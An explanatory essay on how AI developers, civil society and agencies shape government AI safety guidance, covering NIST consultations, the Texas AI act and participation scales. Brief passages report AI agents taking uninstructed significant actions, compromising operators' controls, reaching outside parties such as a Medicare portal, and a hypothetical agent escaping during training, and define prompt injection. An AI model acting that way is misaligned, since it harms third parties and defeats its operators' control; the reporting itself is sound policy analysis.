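# How AI developers and civil society help write government AI safety guidance

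## What government AI safety guidance is and who has a stake in it

Government AI safety guidance is text that a public body issues or formally endorses to set out how companies should build, test or run AI systems safely. It is not legally binding by itself. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all produced such guidance since 2023. Officials often know too little about the newest systems to write this guidance alone. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have much of the necessary knowledge. Civil society has some of the rest. The term loosely covers rights and consumer groups, safety non-profits, independent evaluators, unions and, in some processes, academics. Governments therefore involve outsiders in the drafting, on terms that vary widely from one text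 to the next.

In October 2026, for example, US officials asked developers of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, to share details of certain incidents with two government centres. One is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and the other is at the National Security Agency (NSA). The request covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's controls, as well as near-misses. The National Law Review reports that the sharing is voluntary and comes on top of any report the law already requires.

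The agencies have the authority to make that request, but the developers know what their agents did, so either could have a claim to write it. The wording also settles questions on which agencies and developers might disagree with everyone else: how large an action has to be to count as significant, whether near-misses should be reported, and who receives the reports. They go to a standards agency and an intelligence agency, but could also go to, say, a consumer regulator. A developer would probably prefer few reports and confidential ones, while a group that speaks for the people an agent might harm would probably prefer more reports, and public ones.

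### Kinds of text and their legal effect

How much the authorship matters depends on what happens to a company that ignores the text.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Penalties, court orders or lawsuits, as the statute provides |
| Regulation | An agency, using a power that a statute gives it | Similar penalties, unless a court finds that the agency exceeded its power |
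| Voluntary guidance | A public body | No direct legal consequence |
| Code of practice | A public body, or drafters whose text it approves | The duty in the underlying law remains, and the company has to show that it meets the duty some other way |
| Technical standard | A standards body, often with many company members | No penalty as a rule, but possibly a lost certificate or customer |
| Company commitment | The company itself | Bad publicity; the company can also rewrite the commitment |

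(European usage differs on one point. An EU "regulation" is a law that the European Parliament and the Council pass together, so the EU's AI Act, whose duties the European code of practice for general-purpose AI spells out, would count as a statute in the table.)

Advice on how outside researchers can report security flaws in a company's software appears in nearly all of these forms. In July 2023 many leading AI companies committed to set up channels for such reports, and that October the UK government listed the same practice in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). A technical standard, RFC 9116, defines the format of a small file in which a website owner tells researchers whom to contact. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four allied agencies recommended that file in a guide for software vendors, and advised vendors to acknowledge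 a report within two or three business days. Vendors can ignore the guide, but a binding directive requires US federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends the obligation to suppliers that operate in the European Union, as Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) explains.

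British officials were careful to present their 2023 text as optional. They wrote that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted", called it a potential menu, and left each company to judge which practices applied to it. One practice, an early version of the October 2026 request, was for developers to inform the government when a model reaches a pre-set risk threshold and again before release, once the safeguards are in place.

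### How voluntary text gains force

Guidance carries no penalties of its own. It has practical effect because legislators, buyers, judges and auditors choose to use it for their own purposes.

Texas is the clearest current case of a legislature writing AI rules into law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and appears in the state's business code as the chapter *Artificial Intelligence Protection*. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to cause certain harms, such as inciting self-harm or unlawfully discriminating against a protected class. Only the attorney general can sue. A company has 60 days after receiving notice to fix a violation. If it doesn't, it faces penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

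Under the Texas law, a defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a voluntary catalogue of risks from generative AI and suggested responses to them. Substantially complying with another nationally or internationally recognised risk-management framework also qualifies. Because the law refers to the most recent version, NIST can change the terms of this defence by revising the Profile, without a vote in Texas, and the people who shape the revision help set those terms.

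Still, the reward for following NIST guidance is smaller than some lawyers' summaries suggest. Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, describes it as a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, but the act gives every defendant that presumption, whether or not it follows NIST. The prohibitions depend largely on intent, so a developer who means no harm should rarely need the defence. The attorney general also cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, such as an agent that escapes during training, before release. Law firms tell clients to adopt a NIST framework anyway, as in the National Law Review's *TRAIGA*, and that advice may matter more in practice than the defence. Driscoll found in June 2026 that the state had brought no suits and collected no penalties under the act, so nobody had yet had occasion to use the defence.

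The act appears to be still in force. Driscoll notes that the Texas legislature has no session until 2027, so the nearer threat is federal. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 seeking a single national standard, and the Justice Department set up a task force in January to challenge state AI laws in court. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains that an executive order cannot displace state law on its own, and federal preemption was still only a bill when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) wrote on 22 June. California's governor has signed more state AI laws since then, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), which suggests that Congress had not preempted such laws in the meantime.

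Buyers can achieve a similar result by contract. If a government department or a bank copies a reporting practice into its purchase terms, a supplier that doesn't report an incident is in breach, even if the original guidance was voluntary. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendor obligations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A Senate bill would go further and require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Both are proposals, so they show only where procurement might make reporting more binding.

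Courts may also use the guidance. A person who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a judge or jury can look to published government practices to see what a careful company does. Frances Green, a lawyer who sits on a task force of NIST's AI consortium, argues in the National Law Review that the October 2026 practices are likely to become a benchmark for reasonable care, and that their definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and demands for evidence in litigation. This is a forecast, and she cites no decided case. The agencies expressly disclaimed any intention to give legal or compliance guidance, but that may not help a defendant much, since a claimant can still offer the text as evidence of good practice.

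Auditors have a stake in AI safety guidance because they need criteria to audit against. California now requires companion-chatbot operators to undergo independent child-safety audits and send summaries to the state's attorney general, Blank Rome reports. When such a law doesn't specify the tests, auditors will tend to use whatever guidance has been published. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises a federal scheme for naming AI organisations "trusted partners" without established criteria, which prevents anyone from properly assessing who qualifies. It recommends that NIST publish criteria in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

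### The parties and what they want

The agencies bring legal authority, security expertise and, in some cases, classified information, but they are short of nearly every other resource. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, quoted Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that NIST's AI centre lacks the staff and computing power of the companies whose models it tests. The centre had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Monsanto (2026) reported in *NIST wants your help to secure AI agents* that the centre had also asked the public in January for "concrete examples, best practices, case studies, and actionable recommendations" on securing AI agents. An agency cannot produce most of this material on its own.

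This shortage gives officials an interest in staying on good terms with developers. The companies hand over unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed, under voluntary agreements. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, describes the centre as industry's main liaison within the US government. An office that depends on its counterpart's goodwill has some reason to avoid wording that the counterpart would hate, though the sources offer no instance of its having done so. (The centre has had three names: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The last followed an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident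 Response Practices* explains. The term implies nothing about ability beyond the human level.)

Developers know things that officials don't, such as what their agents' logs show, which controls failed, and whether a proposed practice would work on a real training run. They also bear the burden of following the guidance. Green points out that the October practices call for keeping model weights, intermediate checkpoints, reasoning traces and rejected actions after an incident, and that a company has to reconcile this with its privacy obligations and its usual schedules for deleting data. A candid report to the government might also help someone who later sues. But guidance that matches what a company already does requires little extra work and may protect it in court, so a developer has reasons to want guidance, but also to keep it mild. The Texas act gives some idea of industry's influence.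 Its sponsor first filed a bill with impact assessments and mandatory bias testing, and Driscoll attributes the stripped-down version that passed to industry pushback and the Trump administration's stance on innovation.

Independent evaluators test other people's models. They may see the systems of several developers, which no developer can, and they have less reason to play down a bad result. They want fairly specific conditions for their work. IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, a submission from a policy non-profit, calls for outside testers to have sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. Evaluators also have a stake in the guidance, since a recommendation that developers hire external auditors creates work for them. An evaluator who has to ask a company for access may also hesitate to offend it.

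Rights and consumer groups bring knowledge of what happens after release, such as complaints, refused loans and children in distress. They generally want enforceable duties and remedies for people who are harmed. British officials gave a good reason in 2023 for listening to them. A company that sets its own threshold of acceptable risk is often deciding how much risk other people will carry, and some groups may carry more than others. The officials therefore suggested that developers consult outsiders when setting thresholds and perhaps publish the thresholds. This reasoning applies even to outsiders without technical skill. Academics are more like the evaluators. They contribute measurement methods and a habit of publishing, and they want data and access for research. Some organizations fit more than one category. The Centre for the Governance of AI began at the University of Oxford in 2018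 and became an independent non-profit in 2021. By 2024 it both commented on NIST's drafts and belonged to NIST's consortium (Schuett, *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800-1*).

Some people with a stake fit none of these groups, including outside parties affected by unauthorised agent behaviour. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security firm counts roughly 30 accounts of such behaviour that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. He finds that about half reached an outside party, including Australia's Medicare portal. Under the October practices, developers should notify such parties, but the practices are written for organisations that train and test agents. The writer sells security services, so he has a commercial reason to want guidance for victims, but the gap he describes is real.

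Invitations also leave people out. NIST named developers, service providers, incident responders, academics and officials among those who should attend its May workshop, but not rights or consumer groups. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* nevertheless lists civil society among the workshop's more than 400 participants. The workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) define information sharing as an exchange that includes civil society, but list the key actors as industry, researchers and government.

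Civil society organisations disagree with one another, so it is not obvious which of them NIST would have invited. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a national-security think tank, told officials that prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or email that an agent reads, might be the more important of two threats from agents. The October definition of an incident excludes actions that result from prompt injection, on the ground that an adversary instructed them. The think tank would therefore have defined an incident differently from a safety non-profit worried about agents that misbehave unprompted. The Washington Legal Foundation, a non-profit that argues for free enterprise, would probably defend the Texas clause under which unequal outcomes alone do not prove an intent to discriminate, while a civil-rights group would probably try to delete it.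 An official who offers civil society one seat has to choose between such groups, and the choice will affect which harms the text covers.

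## What counts as writing guidance together

When officials say they are working with stakeholders, they may be giving civil society a vote, a veto or just an early look at a draft. American city planners faced the same ambiguity in the 1960s, when federal anti-poverty and housing programmes called for residents to participate in planning their own neighbourhoods. Two scales of participation from public planning are still in use, and they draw the line between being heard and sharing a decision in different places.

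### Two scales of participation

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked forms of citizen participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the final plan. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme that paid cities to plan the renewal of poor neighbourhoods. On the lowest rung, manipulation, officials appoint people to advisory committees to win their support. On the second, therapy, officials try to correct participants' attitudes. The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation. Under placation, residents may advise as much as they like, but officials keep the right to decide. Under partnership, the sixth rung, residents and officials negotiate and share decisions, and neither can change the ground rules alone. Delegated power gives citizens the dominant say over a plan, for example through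 a majority of seats, and citizen control puts them in full charge.

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Citizen power therefore starts at partnership, the rung above placation. Of the first 75 cities in the Model Cities program, only about fifteen shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those negotiated only after angry demands from residents.

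The second scale is the Spectrum of Public Participation, launched in 1998 by the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body. Three practitioners, Marty Rozelle, Lewis Michaelson and Doug Sarno, developed it. The scale has five levels, and in IAP2 (2018) each comes with a promise from the convener, the body that runs the process.

| Level | What the convener promises | Who decides in the end |
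|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | The convener |
| Consult | To listen, acknowledge concerns and explain how comments influenced the decision | The convener |
| Involve | To work with people throughout, so that the options directly reflect their concerns | The convener |
| Collaborate | To seek advice on every part of the decision and adopt it "to the maximum extent possible" | The convener |
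| Empower | To carry out what the public decides | The public |

Collaborate is the level that matters most here because it sounds like joint authorship, even though the convener still judges how much advice it is possible to adopt. An agency could sincerely promise to collaborate and still reject every sentence that a rights group proposed. Only Empower gives participants the final decision, and it gives them full control over it. The Spectrum has no level at which each side needs the other's agreement, an arrangement close to what Arnstein meant by partnership.

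IAP2 is revising the scale. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), by a consultant who took part in the revision, explains that most agencies could not say how Involve differed from Collaborate. The working group sent its proposals to IAP2's international body in late July 2026, and they were awaiting approval when she wrote. Inform would stop being a level, since one-way communication gives nobody influence. Collaborate would become "Designing Together", in which the public helps create the options, and Empower would become "Delegating Authority". The new names are clearer, but agencies would still transfer decision-making power only at the top level.

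The scales also differ on whether more power is better. IAP2 regards every level as legitimate, depending on the goals, time and resources, while Arnstein thought consultation on its own was a sham. IAP2 seems closer to right about AI guidance, because an agency that needs a text within weeks and has to answer for it afterwards may have good reasons to do no more than consult, though it shouldn't call the result jointly written. Arnstein's ladder is more useful for judging what a convener did. Landscape Partnership, a conservation network, points out that IAP2's Spectrum shows participation only at its best, and the Spectrum has no category for cases where a convener breaks its promise.

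### A definition

A party co-writes guidance if it works on the draft and shares in deciding the final wording, so that the convener cannot settle a disagreement by ignoring that party.

One way to apply this is to ask what a non-profit can still do when it disagrees with an agency about a sentence and has failed to persuade it. The non-profit is a co-writer if it still has some power over the sentence, such as a vote, control of that chapter's draft, or the ability to withhold an agreement that the agency needs. If it can only complain, the agency has consulted it.

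A group that votes against a sentence and loses is still a co-writer because it shared in the decision, though how much influence a vote has depends on the decision rule. A party can also co-write just part of a text, such as a single chapter. A party is a co-writer only in the capacity in which it takes part, so a researcher who drafts a chapter on her own behalf does not make her employer a co-writer.

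A public body can normally refuse to issue or endorse a text, so if that power ruled out co-writing, almost no guidance would count as co-written. When an agency can only accept or reject a finished text, the drafters have real power over the wording, because an agency that wants the guidance has to accept their wording, but they do not have that power if the agency can rewrite any sentence at will. Some agencies might formally have the right to rewrite but never use it, and then whether the guidance was written together depends on evidence of what they normally do.

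### Five questions to put to a process

A single rung on Arnstein's ladder is too coarse to describe a party's part in writing AI guidance. Arnstein contrasted powerful officials with powerless residents, but conceded that neither group was really a single bloc and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. Developers and rights groups are both outside the agency, but their resources are so unequal that they could be on quite different rungs even when they attend the same meetings. The ladder also combines several kinds of power that appear separately in her examples, so it helps to assess each kind for each party.

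Whether guidance was written together depends partly on who set its scope, because the scope determines which harms the text can address. Arnstein describes a public meeting in New Haven where officials asked residents to vote by show of hands on each component of a plan, such as a health clinic, that the residents had no part in drawing up. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. In surveys elsewhere, mothers put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists without knowing that free health insurance might have been an option.

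In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 AI guidance documents, which recommend outside participation partly to rebalance decision-making power. They also cite a review of 80 research articles about software systems built with outside participants, most of whom had no influence over the core objectives. For *It is a sham process with participation*, Roos (2026) interviewed 75 residents about municipal planning in the Norwegian Arctic and identified ten forms of participation. Two gave citizens a chance to influence decisions, but only on matters less relevant to sustainability, the subject of her study.

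The party that sets a text's scope can easily be different from the one that drafts it. A government can commission a text and choose its subject without writing any of it, while the drafters decide all the wording within those limits.

Whoever drafts the guidance decides what words go into the next version. In many cases, that is probably worth more than a vote, since everyone else has to find the time and the arguments to change the text. A consultancy's evaluation of Model Cities, which Arnstein quotes, found that city staff made the major planning decisions and that the policy boards, which had the authority, approved them as a formality.

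Some residents did draft proposals themselves, but the same evaluation found that they had too little time and independent technical help to produce anything but conventional ones. A small non-profit that agreed to draft a chapter on monitoring AI agents without access to any developer's logs would be in much the same position.

**Who sees drafts, and when?** Philadelphia's officials wrote an application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money, then called a hasty meeting of community leaders and asked them to endorse it, though it was too long to review properly in a meeting. If a party first sees a text on the day it votes, it can realistically only accept or refuse it. Parties that see every draft may still have no vote.

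An agency that "consults" people may or may not show them a draft. In the version of the Spectrum that South Australia's government hosts, IAP2's Consult promise includes seeking feedback on drafts and proposals, but the 2018 international wording doesn't mention this. One agency might therefore circulate a full draft while another asks an open question, and both could say they were working at the Consult level.

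**Who can block, or demand reasons?** Blocking a decision and demanding reasons for it are different powers, but both limit a convener's freedom to ignore people. A right to reasons gives people no share in the decision, and under the Spectrum even people whom an agency only consults should hear how their input influenced the outcome. But the right makes a bad refusal more embarrassing and gives the losing side something specific to contest.

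A group can block guidance without drafting any of it. Philadelphia's residents eventually won an arrangement under which the city's planning agency could not send any plan to the city council until a residents' organisation had reviewed it and the two had negotiated their differences. The strength of a block can be hard to judge from outside. The council in Richmond, California agreed to a citizens' veto, but Arnstein found the terms ambiguous and nobody had tested them. A group can also have the power to block without a formal rule. If voluntary guidance depends on a few developers agreeing to follow it, each of them can threaten to refuse, while a consumer group has no such threat to make.

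**Whose names appear as authors?** Names suggest to readers who stands behind a text, so a convener can benefit from listing people even if they wrote none of it. In the 1960s, city housing officials set up subcommittees on minority groups that, according to Arnstein, served mostly as letterheads to promote plans the officials already had. A company lawyer might also supply a clause that an agency issues under its own name, without readers knowing. This is the easiest of the five questions to answer, but the answer is the weakest evidence of power.

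### Hard cases

Suppose an agency invites a safety non-profit to draft a paragraph on reporting near-misses, includes it in the second draft, and deletes it from the third without consulting the non-profit. By the definition, the non-profit did not co-write the guidance, because the agency alone decided whether to keep the paragraph. If the non-profit had voted on the deletion and lost, it would count as a co-writer, even though the published text would be the same.

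This definition has the awkward consequence that, if the agency had kept the paragraph, the non-profit would have written part of the guidance in the ordinary sense but would not have co-written it. The departure from ordinary usage is deliberate, because what matters for civil society's role is whether a seat lets a group secure something that officials would not have chosen anyway. If officials keep a paragraph only because they like it, that is no evidence that the seat gave the group such influence.

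A group that only comments can still have a large effect. Planners in Denver assumed that residents overcharged by local shopkeepers needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shops gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare or salary cheque. The planners and residents then agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions. Arnstein rightly classes this as consultation, because nothing in her account suggests that the residents could have insisted on the change. Commenters whose wording an agency adopts in full are in the same position. They have had influence, possibly more than a group with a seat and a losing vote, but they depended on persuading the agency.

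Philadelphia looks similar on paper but probably does count as writing together. After the hasty meeting, a community spokesman threatened to mobilise a protest against the application unless residents got a couple of weeks to review it and recommend changes. At the next meeting, residents handed over a substitute section on citizen participation, which the city included word for word. The text was still open to change, and the city wanted an endorsement that it could not get with the old wording. The new section replaced a weak advisory role with shared power. Residents later held five of eleven seats on the policy committee and received more than $20,000 a month, partly to pay their own planners and organisers. Someone reading only the finished application could not have distinguished this from a case where officials happened to like a comment.

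Signing a finished text is much easier to classify, because signing alone doesn't make someone a co-writer. Arnstein describes officials collecting residents' signatures for a neighbourhood service centre that would cost $2 million a year. The residents heard only a very general description, and learned after the opening that the centre would refer them to the same old agencies across town. They had not set the scope or drafted anything. Even a well-informed signatory is not a co-writer if the text was already final. A developer's signature on a voluntary code, for instance, means that it has agreed to follow the code, not that it helped draft it. But if refusing to sign can reopen the wording, the signature becomes something to bargain with, as the endorsement was in Philadelphia.

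The last hard case is a reviewer who is named in the document but has no control over it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a good example. Governments initiated the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The report summarises research and makes no specific policy recommendations, so it is not itself safety guidance, but it separates its contributors' roles clearly enough to answer all five questions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the more than 30 writers as contributors. In the acknowledgements, they list about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as reviewers.

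World leaders at the summit gave the report its mandate. After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, his team narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered. A rights group that wanted more on bias would have needed to argue for it during that consultation, because the topic was out of scope by the review stage. The writers had "full discretion" over the content, and the chair had ultimate responsibility. Outside specialists saw early drafts. A later, consolidated draft went to civil society and industry reviewers, a group of senior advisers, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

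The writers took up reviewers' feedback "where appropriate". In their account of the process, Bengio and colleagues mention no veto for reviewers and no duty for the writers to explain why they rejected a comment. The reviewers, including the companies, therefore did not co-write the report. The companies formally had no more power than the civil society organisations, and the government nominees gave only technical feedback. The UK's AI Security Institute supplied part of the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright, but neither of these amounts to writing the report.

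Five of the civil society organisations on the reviewers' list also had people among the writers. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, was a chapter lead, and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI belonged to the writing group. So people from civil society helped write the report, while their organisations only reviewed it. The contributor lists don't show how far an employer's views shaped a writer's chapter. According to its disclaimer, the report also does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or of the chair.

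Readers can compare drafting processes by filling in the table below from the records of each one. A cell left blank for lack of evidence also matters, because a convener who shared power would usually have little reason to hide it.

| Question | What would answer it | Convener | Developers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | The mandate or invitation, and who could add or remove a topic | | | |
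| Who holds the pen? | Who decided what went into each draft, by chapter if necessary | | | |
| Who sees drafts, and when? | The date and recipients of each draft, and the time allowed for a response | | | |
| Who can block, or demand reasons? | Rules on votes or consent, published replies to comments, and any occasion when somebody used the power | | | |
| Whose names appear as authors? | The title page, acknowledgements and signatures, and what each list claims about the people on it | | | |

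## Public consultation

Consultation is the usual way for a public body to get outside help with a text while keeping control of the wording. Before drafting anything, an agency may publish a request for information, a list of open questions like the one NIST's AI centre issued in January 2026 on securing AI agents. It then publishes a draft and sets a deadline for comments, often 30 to 60 days away. Anyone may respond. Staff sort the comments by topic, decide which to accept, and publish a revised text. If the revision is large, they may open another round of comments. Some agencies also publish a record of the comments that explains how they dealt with each one.

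The way staff sort comments can hide disagreement. If a company asks for weaker wording, a consumer group asks for stronger wording, and staff file both under "needs clarification", a manager who reads only the summary won't know that the two disagreed. Outsiders can catch this if there is a comment record, but probably won't otherwise.

### What an agency owes its commenters

US law treats binding rules and voluntary guidance differently. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency issuing a regulation normally has to publish the proposal, let the public comment, and explain the final rule. It also has to respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Roughly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that, if correct, would require changing the rule. The agency can answer similar comments together and reject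 them all, but it has to give reasons. If it ignores a serious objection, someone harmed by the rule can sue, and a court may strike the rule down.

The act exempts general statements of policy from this procedure, and a standards agency's voluntary advice doesn't bind anyone. NIST therefore usually has no legal duty to ask for comments on its guidance or to answer them. A commenter it ignored would also struggle to sue, because a text that imposes no obligations rarely causes an injury that a court would recognise. NIST consults anyway, probably in part because voluntary guidance achieves little if companies don't adopt it. But a rights group that comments on the guidance can't insist on reasons, which it could do if the guidance were a regulation.

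### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST consulted far more on its Cyber AI Profile than the law required. The Profile applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk, to AI. The framework centres on a list of outcomes called Subcategories, such as managing the identities and credentials of authorised users. For each Subcategory, the Profile adds advice on securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI.

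NIST published a concept paper in February 2025, held a public workshop in April, and ran three working sessions in August and September, one for each of those areas. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) followed as a preliminary draft on 16 December. Two of its nine authors worked for NIST, and the other seven came from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. People outside the agency therefore did much of the drafting, but on NIST's behalf, so their role doesn't amount to civil society representation.

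NIST reported that more than 6,500 people had joined the project's community of interest by December. These volunteers offer advice and receive invitations to events. The public had 45 days to comment on the draft. NIST asked how readers would use it, whether its account of the three areas missed anything, which other standards it should cite, and what formats would help. NIST also supplied a template for comments on specific passages and warned that it might have to release any comment under the Freedom of Information Act.

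NIST held a second workshop on 14 January 2026, about two weeks before the comment period ended, and later reported more than 1,400 comments in total. Its papers for the spring sessions described these as comments on the draft, but NIST had earlier explained that the figure covers both the workshop and the written submissions. The figure counts individual comments, so a single company that went through the draft with the template could account for dozens.

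Three more working sessions took place by video on 28 April, 5 May and 12 May, each three hours long. Before each session, NIST circulated an essay that summarised the comments on a few topics, listed options for dealing with them, and in most cases marked the one NIST preferred. Participants could speak, type in the chat or answer anonymous polls, and anyone could email their views until 15 May.

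The next version, which NIST calls the initial public draft, was due in 2026. A roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) also showed a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final text. But NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's web page, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in autumn 2026. The page shows one change, the project's new name, which presumably comes from the executive order on "super intelligence" rather than from a commenter.

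### What the comments changed

Without a revised draft, the best evidence of the comments' effect is the set of options that NIST preferred in the spring. The table lists the main ones. (Zero trust is a security approach that grants no user, device or program access by default. A bill of materials is an inventory of a system's components.)

| Topic | What commenters asked for | What NIST preferred |
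|---|---|---|
| Priority levels | Clearer definitions, different terms or an extra level | To remove the levels |
| The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" | A clearer phrase, and a reminder to apply those practices to AI components | A clearer phrase, without the reminder |
| AI agents | A separate section, or more examples in some or all Subcategories | More material in selected Subcategories |
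| Zero trust | Greater emphasis | More material in selected Subcategories |
| Supply chain | More prominence and more concrete references | A separate section |
| AI bills of materials | Some wanted them in the Profile and others wanted them out | To include them, with a minimum list of contents |
| Format | Files that software can read and people can sort and filter | An Excel workbook alongside the PDF |

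The workbook is the simplest example of NIST giving people what they asked for. On priority levels, NIST went much further than they had asked. The preliminary draft gave each Subcategory a level from 1 to 3 in each of the three areas. The requests NIST summarised in the *Discussion Essay* (2026) for its April session were all for a clearer or finer scale, but NIST presented removing the levels as the most viable option "based on community feedback thus far".

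NIST had decent reasons for leaning towards dropping the priority levels. A hospital and a retailer may need different priorities, an organisation might already use another NIST profile with a conflicting scale, and a ranking could soon go out of date. A security team might also struggle to get funding for work that NIST had ranked lowest. But NIST had announced in December that the Profile would suggest key actions to prioritise, and a small firm that wanted to know where to start would lose that help. NIST left the question open and drafted definitions in case participants persuaded it to keep the levels.

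In a smaller dispute, NIST came closer to refusing a request outright. The draft used the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" where it had nothing specific to AI to add. Commenters called this ambiguous, and NIST proposed to replace it with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". Some commenters also asked for language telling organisations to make sure that established practices cover their AI components and what those components do. NIST wrote a definition that included this almost word for word, but preferred another, under which an organisation's existing cybersecurity programme is "sufficient for AI systems". A company reading that version could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to check. NIST defended the version only as an exact description of what the phrase was meant to convey.

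Some commenters wanted a separate section on agents. In the *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May 5 session, NIST replied that this would make the advice harder to integrate and apply, and that readers liked the existing structure. A week later, in the *Discussion Essay* (2026) on usability, it preferred a separate section for the AI supply chain. There may be a good reason to treat the two differently, but NIST didn't give one, which makes its treatment of agents harder to assess. Commenters also disagreed about whether to include bills of materials. NIST sided with those who wanted them included, though it conceded that a standard list of contents might distract from the Profile's purpose.

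These papers partly serve as a comment record, though NIST had no obligation to write them. They give reasons that a commenter could contest before the next draft. But NIST grouped the comments by theme and named nobody, so a reader can't tell whether a request came from a cloud provider or a privacy group, how many people made it, or what NIST left out of the summary. Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026) published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* sixteen months after the April 2025 event, although NIST had put out a shorter blog post earlier.

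### Who comments and who is heard

Companies have clear incentives to comment even on voluntary guidance. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, told clients in January that the Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. A similar client note, Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, urged companies to comment on another NIST draft by 25 September 2026 so that the final text would give them "adequate flexibility", and added that NIST is generally receptive to thoughtful contributions. Consumer groups might care just as much about the result, but they rarely have law firms alerting them to each draft.

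Political scientists have studied whether comments from business have more effect than other comments. Golden (1998), in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process*, examined the comments on eleven rules from three US agencies and found no undue business influence. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, used a larger sample of almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation, then checked whether the agency moved in that direction between the proposed and final rule. Final rules tended to shift towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what others wanted. The effect was stronger when a larger share of the comments came from business.

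This is fairly good evidence that business comments predict changes, but weaker evidence that they cause them. A company that sends a comment may also phone or meet officials, and its comment may contain better technical information. An agency persuaded by better information isn't necessarily captured, though the result still favours those who can afford to produce that information.

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, found a similar pattern at a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews rules before agencies issue them. Across more than 1,500 regulations, a rule was more likely to change during review if only business groups had lobbied the office, but not if only public interest groups had. This makes it less likely that the 2006 result was a quirk of the rules in that sample, though the study is not a replication because it concerns lobbying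 of a different body.

All of these studies concern binding rules, and the bias could be larger or smaller for voluntary guidance. It might be larger because the agency needs companies to adopt the text and doesn't have to answer anyone else. It might be smaller because companies have less to lose from a text they can ignore, and so may put less effort into changing it. A researcher should be able to test this on the Cyber AI Profile by requesting the comments once NIST publishes its next draft and applying much the same method as Yackee and Yackee.

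It isn't always obvious whom a commenter speaks for. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a non-profit, filed comments supporting the Profile through two of its initiatives, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council. The Coalition's members are cybersecurity companies, so counting its comment as civil society's would overstate how much civil society took part.

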